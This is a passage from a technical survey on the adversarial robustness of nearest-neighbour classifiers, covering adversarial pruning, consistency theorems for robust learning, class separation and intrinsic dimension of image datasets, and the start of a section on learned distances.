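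Vos and Verwer's ceiling helps separate the limits of the data from those of the classifier. For T-shirts and shirts at r = 0.1, pruning kept 96% of the training images, so some classifier could be robustly correct on at least 96% of them at an L-infinity budget of 0.05. But the average radius of pruned 1-NN was 0.031 on the correctly classified test images in the sample, so at most 62% of those images could have had a radius of 0.05 or more. Ordinary accuracy was 82%, so robust accuracy was at most about 51%. Conflicts between training labels explain little of the gap between 96% and 51%, so deleting more examples is unlikely to be the best way to reduce it.

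## What the guarantees promise with unlimited data (2020 to 2022)

Adversarial pruning makes 1-NN as robust on the training set as any classifier can be, but this does not show how the pruned classifier will perform on new inputs. One way to study that is to find what the classifier approaches as the training set grows without limit. The natural target for accuracy is the Bayes-optimal classifier, but by 2021 researchers had proposed three different targets for robustness, and 1-NN does not reach all of them.

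### Accurate but never robust

Robust 1-NN aims to be robust wherever the Bayes-optimal classifier is. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that this can be a poor goal, because the Bayes-optimal classifier may not be robust anywhere. In their example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of a positive label at x is

η(x) = 1/2 + (1/2) sin(4πx/r).

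(The printed formula lacks the second factor of 1/2, so its values run from −1/2 to 3/2 and cannot be probabilities.)

If r is 0.1, this wave repeats 20 times between 0 and 1, and the Bayes-optimal classifier changes its label every 0.025. It is right about 82% of the time, but every input is within 0.025 of a point it labels differently, so its astuteness at radius 0.1 is zero. A classifier that labels every input positive is right only half the time, but no perturbation can change its prediction, so its astuteness is 1/2.

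### The most astute classifier

Yang and colleagues had already defined a target that avoids this problem, the r-optimal classifier. To construct it, choose two sets of inputs, S₊ and S₋, that maximise

P(x is in S₊ and its label is positive) + P(x is in S₋ and its label is negative),

subject to the two sets being at least 2r apart. The r-optimal classifier gives the positive label to everything within r of S₊ and the negative label to everything within r of S₋. Its labels elsewhere do not affect its astuteness.

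No classifier has higher astuteness than the r-optimal classifier. Any classifier has a set of inputs that it labels positive with a robustness radius of at least r, and a corresponding set for the negative label. Its astuteness is exactly the sum above for these two sets. If a point in one set were less than 2r from a point in the other, their midpoint would be less than r from both and would need both labels. The two sets therefore satisfy the constraint, so their sum cannot exceed the maximum. The r-optimal classifier reaches the maximum by construction.

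With r = 0, the constraint disappears and the r-optimal classifier is the Bayes-optimal one. In the wave example, the constant classifier is r-optimal. Any change of label creates a band 2r wide in which no example counts towards astuteness. This lowers astuteness by about r, and choosing the best place for the change regains at most 0.16r.

The choice between the Bayes-optimal and r-optimal classifiers as the target matters most when many inputs lie near the boundary between the classes. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) prove that if at most a fraction ε of inputs lies within r of the Bayes-optimal boundary, the Bayes-optimal classifier's astuteness and the r-optimal classifier's accuracy are each at most ε below the best possible.

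With noisy labels, two classifiers can have similar scores yet disagree on half of all inputs. For example, suppose inputs fill a square with sides of length 2, and 51% of labels are positive in the upper half and 49% in the lower half. The Bayes-optimal classifier separates the halves and has an accuracy of 51%. At radius 0.05, it is robust on 95% of inputs, so its astuteness is about 48.5%. A constant classifier has an astuteness of 50%, so it is r-optimal by a small margin.

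### Convergence at a slightly smaller radius

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a learning method r-consistent if its astuteness approaches the best possible on every distribution. More exactly, for any small positive ε, δ and γ, there must be a sample size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

astuteness at radius r − γ ≥ best possible astuteness at radius r − ε.

Here ε is subtracted from the best astuteness and γ from the radius. The method needs the slack γ because a boundary learned from a finite sample is rarely in exactly the right place.

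Suppose r is 1, half of the examples are positive and lie at a single point, and the negatives are spread around a circle of radius 2 centred on that point. The ideal boundary is a circle of radius 1, which gives every example a robustness radius of 1. 1-NN instead separates the centre from each training negative with a straight line halfway between them. These lines form a polygon that touches the ideal circle only in the directions of the training negatives, so a new negative between two of them is slightly less than 1 from the polygon. If the nearest training negative is 0.1 radians away, the new negative's robustness radius is at most 0.995. The astuteness of 1-NN at radius 1 is therefore 1/2 however large the training set, but at radius 0.99 it approaches 1 as the training set grows.

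### Why 1-NN succeeds where histograms fail

The simplest case is an r-separated distribution, in which the two classes occupy regions more than 2r apart. Labels are then certain, and the best possible astuteness is 1. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri found that some methods do not approach this astuteness, even though their accuracy approaches 100%.

They studied methods that label an input by a weighted vote of the training examples, with weights that depend on where the examples lie but not on their labels. 1-NN gives all the weight to the nearest example, and k-NN gives 1/k to each of the k nearest. In 1977 Stone proved that such a method reaches Bayes-optimal accuracy under three conditions:

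- In the limit, the examples far from an input lose all their weight.
- The largest weight of any single example shrinks to zero.
- On average over inputs, no group of examples receives more than a fixed multiple of its fair share of the weight.

For r-separated data, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's Theorem 12 needs only a stricter version of Stone's condition on far-away examples. For any two distances a < b, an adversary moves a random input by up to a, to whichever point gives the most weight to examples more than b away. The expected value of this weight must go to zero as the training set grows. This is stricter than Stone's condition because it covers every point the adversary can reach, not only the original input.

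1-NN violates Stone's condition on single examples because the nearest example always has a weight of 1. Its error therefore stays at 18% in a region with 10% label noise. On r-separated data there is no noise to average out, so one nearby example is enough.

1-NN meets the stricter condition because of the triangle inequality. If a training example lies within s of an input, it is at most s + e away after the input moves by e. On r-separated data, every example of the other class starts more than 2r from the input, so it is still more than 2r − e away after the move. The label therefore cannot change while e is at most r − s/2, which is 0.09 when r = 0.1 and s = 0.02. As the number of training examples n grows, s shrinks to zero for all but a vanishing share of inputs, so plain 1-NN is r-consistent on r-separated data. The same is true of k-NN whenever k/n goes to zero.

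A histogram classifier divides the input space into boxes and takes a majority vote in each. It starts with one box around all the data and repeatedly splits any box with too many examples into equal parts. If the limit on examples per box grows with n, but more slowly than n, the histogram's accuracy converges to that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. The problem is that empty boxes get the negative label by default.

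In Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's example, the positives are uniform between 0 and 1/4 and the negatives between 1/2 and 1. The classes are 0.25 apart, so the data are r-separated for r = 0.1. The box from 0.25 to 0.5 never contains a training example, and the histogram always labels it negative. A positive input between 0.15 and 0.25 is less than 0.1 from this box, so an adversary can move it into the box and change its predicted label. These inputs make up 40% of the positives, or 20% of all inputs if the two classes are equally likely. The astuteness is then 0.8, however much training data there is.

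On the same data, 1-NN puts the boundary near 0.375, halfway across the empty region. Every input then has a robustness radius of about 0.125 or more, and the astuteness at 0.1 approaches 1. Stone's theorem does not cover how a classifier behaves in the empty region because no test input comes from it, but an adversary can move an input there. Unlike the histogram, 1-NN has a sensible rule for labelling such inputs.

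Kernel classifiers, which weight every training example by a function of its distance, also pass the test if the weight falls faster than any power of the distance, as the usual bell-shaped Gaussian weight does.

### Pruned 1-NN on any distribution

When the classes overlap, plain 1-NN is not r-consistent, since its robustness radius shrinks to zero wherever labels are uncertain. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's Theorem 18 covers methods that apply adversarial pruning at radius r and then train on the remaining examples. The condition on far-away examples is the same as before, but it applies to the remaining examples and averages over them instead of over new inputs. By Corollary 19, k-NN meets this condition on every two-class distribution if k/n goes to zero. Pruned 1-NN is therefore r-consistent without any assumption about separation or noise.

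For 1-NN, the argument runs as follows:

1. Kept examples with different labels are more than 2r apart, so 1-NN is correct and robust at all of them. Its astuteness on the training set is at least the share of examples kept, and no classifier can exceed this share.
2. The r-optimal classifier cannot exceed it either. With enough data, the r-optimal classifier's astuteness on the training set is close to its true astuteness, which is the best possible. The pruned classifier's astuteness on the training set is therefore at least about the best possible.
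3. To extend this to new inputs, cover almost all of the data distribution with a finite number of small balls. If the classifier is correct and robust at a training example, it gives the same label everywhere in that example's ball, with only a slightly smaller radius. There are finitely many ways to label the balls, so a large enough sample estimates the accuracy of all of them well at the same time.

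The third step is the crucial one, because the algorithm chose the classifier to do well on this training set. The step would fail without the slack in the radius, because the classifier's behaviour at one example would then imply nothing about the inputs around it.

The theorem also shows that pruned 1-NN can be r-consistent without settling on one boundary. Wang and colleagues had rejected the largest separated subset because its boundary can move from one sample to the next. Suppose the data lie on a line, with equally dense classes on either side of 0. A required gap of 1 can put the boundary anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, but all these boundaries have the same astuteness at radius 0.5 and are r-optimal. The theorem gives no guarantee at a particular input near 0, which is the kind of guarantee Wang and colleagues wanted.

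Corollary 19 also assumes that the pruning, the classifier and the adversary all use the same distance, which was not true in Yang and colleagues' experiments. It requires the largest separated subset, so it does not cover the greedy algorithms that people use for three or more classes.

High astuteness may also reduce accuracy, because r stays fixed as the data grow. In the wave example, adversarial pruning at r = 0.1 keeps either all the positives or all the negatives, whichever is more common in the sample. 1-NN then gives every input the same label and is right half the time. Kontorovich and Weiss's version uses the data to choose a separation that reduces the error, so it would approach the optimal accuracy of 82%, but with almost no robustness at r = 0.1.

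### A test on two crescents

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested their predictions on the two crescents of the Halfmoon dataset. They computed astuteness exactly for 1-NN and histograms, measuring perturbations in the L-infinity norm.

Without noise, the crescents are r-separated for r = 0.1. As the training set grew, the astuteness of plain 1-NN at that radius approached 1, while the histogram's approached 0.5. More data made the histogram worse, probably because its boxes became smaller and more of the positive inputs had an empty box within reach. Its astuteness would be 0.5 if every positive input had an empty box within reach.

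On the noisy data, they pruned at r = 0.1 and measured astuteness at 0.09, which leaves a slack of 0.01. Pruned 1-NN approached about 0.8 and the pruned histogram about 0.7. They did not report the best possible astuteness on this data, so it is unclear whether 0.8 is the limit the theorem predicts. The share of examples that survived pruning would have given a good estimate of that limit. The exact attack they used was designed for Euclidean nearest neighbours, so the classifier and the adversary probably used different distances here too.

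The results agree with the theory on a two-dimensional problem with plenty of data, but they give little idea of how large a training set has to be in higher dimensions.

### One radius for every input

The r-optimal classifier depends on a radius chosen in advance, and no single radius may suit the whole dataset. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate this with four equally likely points in the plane. The negative at (−1, 0.9) and the positive at (−1, 1.1) are much closer together than the negative at (1, 0.9) and the positive at (1, 2).

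At r = 0.1, a horizontal boundary at height 1 has perfect astuteness. But it passes within 0.1 of the negative on the right, which could have a robustness radius of 0.55 with a different boundary. Raising r to 0.5 would favour a boundary with more room on the right, but no classifier could then be astute at both points on the left, so the best possible astuteness would fall to 3/4. Plain 1-NN doesn't require a choice of r. It places the boundary halfway between the points in each pair, at height 1 on the left and 1.45 on the right.

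*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) turns this behaviour into a new target, called the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes-optimal classifier. This classifier gives the Bayes-optimal label wherever data occur, and elsewhere it copies the Bayes-optimal label of the nearest point where data occur. It is in effect 1-NN with unlimited, perfectly labelled training data. Chowdhury and Urner independently proposed essentially the same classifier under the name "margin-canonical Bayes".

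The new target also replaces the ball of fixed radius around each input x with the set of points that are closer to x than to any place where the other label is at least as likely. The adversary may move x to any point in this set. If the positives lie between 0 and 1 on a line and the negatives between 3 and 4, an input at 1 should keep its label when moved to any point below 2. If the negatives lay between 1.2 and 2.2 instead, the limit would be 1.1.

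A finite sample again requires some slack, so the distance from x to x′ must be less than κ times the distance from x′ to the other side, where κ is a number below 1. With κ = 0.5, the input at 1 in the first case has to keep its label only up to about 1.67. A method is neighbourhood-consistent if, for every κ below 1, its astuteness over these regions approaches the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Accuracy and robustness cannot conflict under this definition, because the regions of differently labelled inputs never overlap.

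Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also state that no equally accurate classifier can be robust over larger regions at every input. This claim seems to hold only if there is a gap between the classes. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, so the Bayes-optimal boundary is at 0.5. The region for an input at 0.9 extends down only to 0.7, the midpoint between 0.9 and the boundary, although the Bayes-optimal classifier gives the same label down to 0.5. The regions for all other inputs also end halfway to the boundary, so larger regions are possible at every input.

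### Noise rules out a single neighbour

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use the same distribution, with η(x) = x, to show that 1-NN is not neighbourhood-consistent in general. The same is true of k-NN if k grows no faster than log n. Even the accuracy of 1-NN is suboptimal on this distribution, approaching 2/3 compared with 3/4 for the Bayes-optimal classifier.

For larger k, the vote must be right throughout a region, which is difficult close to the boundary because the more likely label has only a small lead there. Where 60% of the labels are positive, a vote among 13 neighbours (roughly log n for a million examples) goes negative about 23% of the time. The region contains many separate groups of neighbours, and an adversary needs only one whose vote is wrong.

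If k grows faster than log n while k/n goes to zero, k-NN is neighbourhood-consistent on every distribution. The log n condition comes from counting the different sets of neighbours that points in space can have. In a fixed dimension, this number grows like a power of n. The chance that a given set produces a misleading vote falls exponentially in k, so when k grows faster than log n, the chance that any of the sets does so goes to zero. The theorem for general weighted votes uses the same count, which Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call the splitting number.

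This also bears on a question Wang and colleagues left open. Their proof that k-NN becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier needed k of order √(dn log n), which is about 5,300 for a million examples in the plane. For the closely related 2021 target, k = (log n)² is enough, which is about 190 for the same million examples. Both figures leave out constant factors.

Plain 1-NN can still be neighbourhood-consistent on data without noise. Suppose labels are certain, the classes are at least D apart, and a training example lies within s of the input. By the triangle inequality, 1-NN is then correct throughout the input's region if s is less than D(1 − κ)/(1 + κ). With D = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, s must be below about 0.067. As the training set grows, nearly every input will have a training example this close. On such data, plain 1-NN therefore reaches both the neighbourhood-preserving target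 and, for any r below D/2, the r-optimal one.

Pruning at a fixed radius does not fix the noisy case for every distribution. For example, if the data lie on a line, with positives below 0 and negatives twice as dense above 0, pruning with a gap of 1 moves the boundary to about −0.5. This boundary is r-optimal for r = 0.5, but the classifier mislabels every positive between −0.5 and 0, however large the training set.

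Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's 2021 experiments used kernel classifiers rather than nearest neighbours. The data were overlaid circles at several scales, with 20% of the labels flipped. When the kernel's weight fell exponentially with distance, astuteness approached the optimal 0.8 for κ of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, more slowly for the larger values. When the weight fell only as a power of the distance, accuracy was good but astuteness got worse as κ rose. Each figure averages results over only 60 test points, so it could easily be off by five percentage points.

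### Robustness defined by the data

Chowdhury and Urner similarly define an adaptive robust error. A classifier errs at an input if it gives the wrong label, or if its label changes anywhere inside the largest ball around that input on which their target classifier's label is constant. They published the full argument as *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

The title describes a consequence of the definition, which never requires the target classifier to be more robust than it already is. Its adaptive robust error therefore equals its ordinary error. In the wave example, it counts as perfectly robust at every input that it labels correctly, although a change of 0.025 is enough to flip its label. The flip is justified if such a small change really does alter which label is more likely, but that makes the classifier no safer against an adversary with a budget of 0.1. The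 adaptive radius depends on the data rather than on what the adversary can do, so a low adaptive robust error does not imply a low robust error at a fixed radius.

The adaptive error depends on the unknown data distribution, so Chowdhury and Urner also define a version on a training set. Around each training example they draw a ball whose radius is a fraction c of the distance to the nearest example of another class. The classifier should give every point in the ball that example's label. If c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels cannot overlap. Plain 1-NN already meets this requirement on its own training set with c = 1/2, because its certified radius at each training example is half the distance to the nearest example of another class.

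Other classifiers have to learn this behaviour, so Chowdhury and Urner train on random points from the balls. They tested this with c = 2/3 on small neural networks, but not on 1-NN. On four of five artificial datasets, adaptive augmentation gave a lower adaptive robust error than either no augmentation or augmentation with balls of a fixed size.

Chowdhury and Urner's theorem about 1-NN concerns only its accuracy. If each input determines its label, the error of 1-NN trained on the augmented data still goes to zero as the sample grows. The proof uses the distance from an input to each whole ball, and they state that it also works for random points from the balls. That claim looks doubtful if the random points replace the original examples, as they do in the printed definition. For example, with a positive example at 0 and a negative one at 10, both balls have a radius of 5, and the random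 points might be −4.95 and 5.05. An input at 0.1 is then closer to the negative point, although it is right beside the original positive example.

### No rate and no certificate

The consistency theorems of 2020 and 2021 guarantee that some sample size is large enough, but they do not give it, and no single size works for all r-separated distributions. Suppose that the data occupy the corners of a 25-dimensional unit cube, and that each corner has a fixed label chosen by a coin flip. Under L-infinity distance, any two corners are 1 apart, so the data are r-separated for r = 0.4. The cube has about 33.6 million corners, so a training set of 60,000 examples contains less than 0.2% of them, and any classifier can only guess the labels of the rest. Plain 1-NN is r-consistent on this distribution, but at this sample size its astuteness is at best about 1/2.

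Chowdhury and Urner's theorem does come with an explicit sample size. Let ρ be a distance such that at most a share ε of inputs lies within ρ of the boundary. For inputs in the unit cube of dimension d, their proof needs

n ≥ 3^d × d^(d/2) / (e × ε × δ × ρ^d),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. The proof allows an error of ε from each of two sources, so the total is at most 2ε. With ε and δ of 0.05 and ρ of 0.1, this is about 265,000 examples in two dimensions and about 9 × 10²¹ in ten. A user would also have to know ρ, and the guarantee would still cover only accuracy.

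The half-margin certificate requires none of this and holds for any distribution and sample size, whereas the consistency theorems cannot certify any individual prediction of a trained classifier.

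## Whether image datasets meet the conditions (2018 to 2023)

The half-margin certificate holds on any dataset, but the radius it certifies may be too small to be useful. Certifying a budget of ε requires a margin of more than 2ε. A margin this large is likely when the classes lie far apart (separation) and every test input has a training example of its own class nearby (density). Published measurements suggest that the standard image datasets have enough separation but far too little density.

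### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), three of whom had also worked on adversarial pruning, measured separation on four datasets. These were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes). For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using L-infinity distance with pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column of the table gives the smallest such distance within the training set, divided by 2ε.

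| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Training distance ÷ 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Every ratio is above 1, so no two differently labelled training images are close enough for an adversary to move both to the same point. Vos and Verwer's ceiling on robust accuracy is therefore 100% for these training sets.

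Yang and colleagues first had to remove a few images from two of the datasets. They removed three of the 73,257 SVHN images. Two were copies of the same picture, one labelled 1 and the other 5, and the third was clearly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures occur twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other images are very noisy. A single duplicate with conflicting labels reduces the minimum distance to zero, so the minimum is of little use for an uncleaned dataset.

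At the usual budgets, adversarial pruning by L-infinity distance between pixels would delete nothing from MNIST or CIFAR-10, so pruned 1-NN would be the same classifier as plain 1-NN. On CIFAR-10, no two images would conflict unless the pruning radius exceeded 0.106, more than three times the budget. The earlier pruning experiments deleted many images because they reduced the images to 25 components and required larger gaps.

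These are distances between sampled images, and the full distribution may contain closer pairs. But none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within 0.220 of a training image from another class. If the test images are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of new images from the same source would be that close. Yang and colleagues warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security about messier applications.

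The measurements also don't show whether image datasets meet the conditions for L2 budgets. The L2 distance between two images is never smaller than the L-infinity distance, so differently labelled CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart in L2, but the usual L2 budget of 0.5 requires a distance of more than 1.

### What separation guarantees

Some researchers had argued that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict. Yang and colleagues prove that they need not conflict if every two classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define a score:

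f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest point of class i) / r.

The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. At an image of class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the score for y stays the lowest. If the CIFAR-10 classes really are 0.212 apart, this classifier is perfectly accurate and has a robustness radius of at least 0.106 at every image.

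The proof is the half-margin argument with the distance to the correct class set to zero. This distance is zero because "the nearest point of class i" can be any image the class could contain, even one outside the training set. Yang and colleagues note that their classifier therefore differs from 1-NN on any finite sample. The two coincide only in the limit of infinite data, where plain 1-NN is r-consistent on separated classes.

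To check that neural networks can represent such a classifier, they trained networks with the test images included. These networks resisted attacks on 99.98% of test images from MNIST, 99.90% from SVHN and 99.99% from CIFAR-10. Without access to the test set, their best network resisted the same kind of attack on only 52% of CIFAR-10 test images. Networks given standard adversarial training resisted attacks on about 93% of the training images but 44% of the test images. The networks could fit a robust boundary around the images they had seen, but this robustness did not generalise to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

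### Concentration as a weaker form of separation

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask when a robust classifier can exist if a few images may violate the separation. They call a class concentrated if nearly all of its probability lies in a set of volume at most C × e^(−nε), where n is the number of pixel values, ε is an L2 budget and C does not depend on ε.

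They prove that a classifier can have low robust error only if at least one class is concentrated in this sense. Every image it labels robustly must lie at least ε inside the region with that label. In high dimensions, removing a thin outer layer removes almost all of a region's volume. For example, removing a layer 0.01 deep from a ball of radius 1 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image leaves 0.99^3072 of its volume, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

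Concentration alone is not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore define strong concentration, which requires each class to have a set that contains all but a share δ of its images. At most a share γ of each class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. They prove that some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ. If both shares are zero, the condition is ordinary separation. A few duplicate images with conflicting labels would reduce the minimum distance between classes to zero but add only slightly to the error.

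"Concentration" has a nearly opposite meaning in much of the earlier literature. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) covers proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable because of "concentration of measure". For example, when data is spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any set of reasonable size covers almost the whole sphere once it is slightly expanded. If a classifier errs on such a set, nearly every input is close to an error. Pal and colleagues construct a distribution, packed tightly around one point of the sphere, for which this kind of argument gives no useful bound and a robust classifier exists.

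They infer that natural images are concentrated because people recognise them robustly, which is weaker evidence than the measured distances between classes. Their general theorems also prove only that a robust classifier exists, without showing how to learn it. A class with a small volume can still take many examples to cover. For example, a flat 26-dimensional sheet has zero volume in 3,072 dimensions, but it takes an enormous number of examples to put one near every point on it.

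### Why density costs so much

A set of training examples is a δ-cover if every possible input lies within δ of at least one of them. Halving δ requires about 2^d times as many examples, where d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the data vary. For images, d can be much smaller than the number of pixel values.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated d from the distances between neighbouring images. If the number of examples within a distance R grows like R^d, the m-th nearest neighbour is about m^(1/d) times as far away as the nearest. The twentieth neighbour is then about 4.5 times as far away in two dimensions, but only 1.12 times as far in 26. The estimator compares the distance to the k-th neighbour, T_k, with the distances T_j to the closer ones:

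d ≈ 1 / (average of log(T_k/T_j) over all images and all j below k).

The estimates rise with k, which Pope and colleagues set to 3, 5, 10 and 20.

| Dataset | Pixel values | Estimated d | Extra data needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 | 128 to 8,192 times |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 to 19 | 512 to 524,288 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 8,192 to 67 million times |

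Halving the typical distance to a neighbour on MNIST would therefore take between 8 million and 490 million images instead of 60,000. On CIFAR-10 it would take between 410 million and 3.4 trillion instead of 50,000. Ten times as much CIFAR-10 data would shorten the distance by only 8% to 16%.

These estimates are uncertain because the method can badly underestimate high dimensions when examples are scarce. Pope and colleagues tested it on dog pictures from a generative network, whose number of free inputs sets an upper limit on the dimension. The estimates were near 10 with 10 free inputs, but levelled off at about 32 with 64 or 128. When they added noise to CIFAR-10 that raised its dimension to at least 2,560, the estimates rose only to between 136 and 197. CIFAR-10 may therefore need even more data than the table suggests.

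Three other estimators gave values from 7 to 25 for MNIST and from 7 to 96 for CIFAR-10. Pope and colleagues trusted them less because their estimates for generated pictures did not match the expected dimension. For this reason, *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) uses the same main estimator, with k = 20. The choice of estimator matters because halving the distance takes 128 times as much data if d is 7 and about 8 × 10²⁸ times as much if d is 96.

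A high intrinsic dimension also makes 1-NN easier to attack when the order of the neighbours stays the same. Suppose the nearest example has the right label and is at distance 1, and the nearest example of another class is the twentieth neighbour. In two dimensions, the twentieth neighbour is at a distance of about 4.5, so half the margin between the two distances is about 1.7. In 26 dimensions, it is at about 1.12, and half the margin is only 0.06.

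Amsaleg and colleagues have argued since 2017 that vulnerability increases with intrinsic dimension. They use a local version of intrinsic dimension, which *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) describes as the smallest number of hidden variables needed to represent each data point. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) proves the effect again for systems that rank items by distance. As the local dimension rises, the perturbation needed to move an item up the ranking shrinks relative to the original distances and varies less around its average.

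### A sampling theorem for 1-NN

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell worked out how dense the training set has to be in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. They assume that each class lies on its own surface and that labels are certain. Let D be the smallest distance between two classes. Their Theorem 3 states that 1-NN is correct under every perturbation of up to ε if the training set is a δ-cover with

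δ ≤ D − 2ε.

This follows from the half-margin certificate, since every input on the surfaces then has a margin of at least D − δ.

They compare this with a simple model of adversarial training, a learner guaranteed to be correct only within D/2 of each training example. An attacked input can be as far as ε + δ from the nearest training example of its class. The guarantee therefore covers every attacked input only if ε + δ is at most D/2. The largest allowed δ is exactly half the value for 1-NN.

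These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also construct a case where they can compute exactly how many examples each method needs. Each class fills one of two parallel, flat d-dimensional patches. The ball-based learner needs at least 2^(d/2) times as many examples as 1-NN, which is about 90 times for d = 13 and 8,192 times for d = 26. The comparison uses the worst classifier consistent with the learner's guarantee. A real network may also classify points outside the balls correctly, so the theorem does not show that adversarial training needs this much data.

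Their experiment with two parallel planes supports the prediction. After adversarial training, networks still had adversarial examples within the budget used for training, and these became easier to find as the number of surrounding dimensions rose. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 6,498 made the networks more robust, but still less robust than 1-NN with 450 points. This setting strongly favours 1-NN because the training points form the same grid on both planes, which puts the 1-NN boundary exactly halfway between them.

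They also tested nearest neighbours on MNIST by attacking an adversarially trained network with L-infinity perturbations and giving the resulting images to the nearest-neighbour classifier. Its accuracy was similar to the network's for perturbation limits up to 0.3, the limit used in training. At a limit of 0.5, nearest neighbours classified 78% of the images correctly, while the network classified none correctly.

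The attack behind the 78% figure targeted a different classifier, so the figure is not the robust accuracy of nearest neighbours. Exact calculations by Wang, Liu and colleagues put the robust accuracy of Euclidean 1-NN on MNIST at about 73% for a budget of only 0.1, and robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell did fool the nearest-neighbour classifier when they instead moved images away from neighbours of the right class and towards neighbours of other classes, but the same images did not fool the network. They argue that some of these changes should alter the label. They judge that most people would read one altered 0 as an 8, while the network still classified it as a 0 with 91% confidence.

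### How far short the image datasets fall

The theorem and the measured separations give a target for how dense the training data should be. For CIFAR-10, the required δ is 0.212 − 2 × 0.031 = 0.150. Comparing this with the actual density requires the typical distance from a test image to its nearest training image.

In an extra experiment, Yang and colleagues gave every image a random label and measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. With ten classes, this ignores only about a tenth of the training images, so the result is close to the distance to the nearest training image of any class. The nearest image of the right class cannot be closer than that. The last column uses Pope and colleagues' range for d to estimate how much more data would bring the average distance down to the target.

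| Dataset | Required δ | Approximate average distance | Ratio | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.537 | 0.904 | 1.7 | 40 to 900 times |
| SVHN | 0.032 | 0.271 | 8.5 | 2 × 10⁸ to 4 × 10¹⁷ times |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.150 | 0.475 | 3.2 | 3 × 10⁶ to 10¹³ times |

Density is therefore the condition that image datasets fail. CIFAR-10 images are about three times too far from their neighbours, and reducing the average distance to the target would take millions to trillions of times as much data. Even then, the data might not form a cover, which requires every possible image to be that close to a training image.

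In another respect, the target is too strict, because it treats every image as if it were as close to another class as the closest pair in the dataset. MNIST also misses its target, yet 1-NN is provably robust on most MNIST test images at this budget. For the average CIFAR-10 test image, the nearest training image of another class is 0.479 away, so a training image of the right class within 0.417 would be enough. That might take only 5 to 30 times as much data if images of other classes came no closer as the dataset grew. They would come closer, so the requirement for a typical image probably lies between this estimate and the one in the table.

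The random-label experiment also shows that pixel distance reveals little about the class of a CIFAR-10 image. When a random tenth of the training images is ignored, the average distance to the nearest remaining one is 0.475. Ignoring all images of the right class instead raises it only to 0.479. The increase would be far larger if the nearest image of the right class were usually much closer than any other. The average margin is therefore probably about 0.01 or less, counting misclassified images as zero, while a budget of 0.031 requires a margin of 0.062. This applies to 1-NN with L-infinity distance, and Euclidean distance ranks neighbours differently.

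### Filling the gaps between examples

A classifier needs far fewer examples if it can make assumptions about the images between them. Pal and colleagues assume that each class lies close to a linear subspace, a flat set that contains every weighted combination of its points. If a class fills a 13-dimensional subspace, weighted combinations of 13 linearly independent training images cover all of it.

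Their classifier writes the input as a weighted combination of a few training images plus a small error, and takes a majority vote among those images' labels. They prove that the classifier uses the same training images throughout a region bounded by flat faces, so the label is certified there. Unlike a ball of fixed radius, the region can extend far in some directions.

Pal and colleagues tested their classifier on MNIST against randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. With every image scaled to an L2 length of 1, smoothing certified fewer than 10% of images against changes larger than about 0.06. They then attacked the smoothed network with changes that stayed inside their own certified regions. Its accuracy fell below 10% when the changes could be as large as about 0.4, while their classifier could still recover the right class. Restricting the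 attack to these regions favours their method, and they also looked for changes that smoothing certifies and their method does not. Their guarantee assumes that the training images lie exactly on the subspaces, and they acknowledge that real datasets might not have this structure.

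## Learned distances and learned prototypes with certified radii (2018 to 2026)

Pruning keeps the distance fixed and selects which training examples to store. Since 2018, several groups have instead learned the distance or the stored points, often using a certified radius as the training objective. Others measure distance between the internal features of a neural network rather than between pixels. This could help with the shortage of nearby examples on CIFAR-10, since that shortage depends on the distance used.

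### Training a distance to be hard to attack

Metric learning adjusts a distance so that examples of the same class are close together and examples of different classes are far apart. The usual choice is a Mahalanobis distance, which applies a linear map G to both inputs and then takes the Euclidean distance between the results. G can stretch informative directions and shrink noisy ones.

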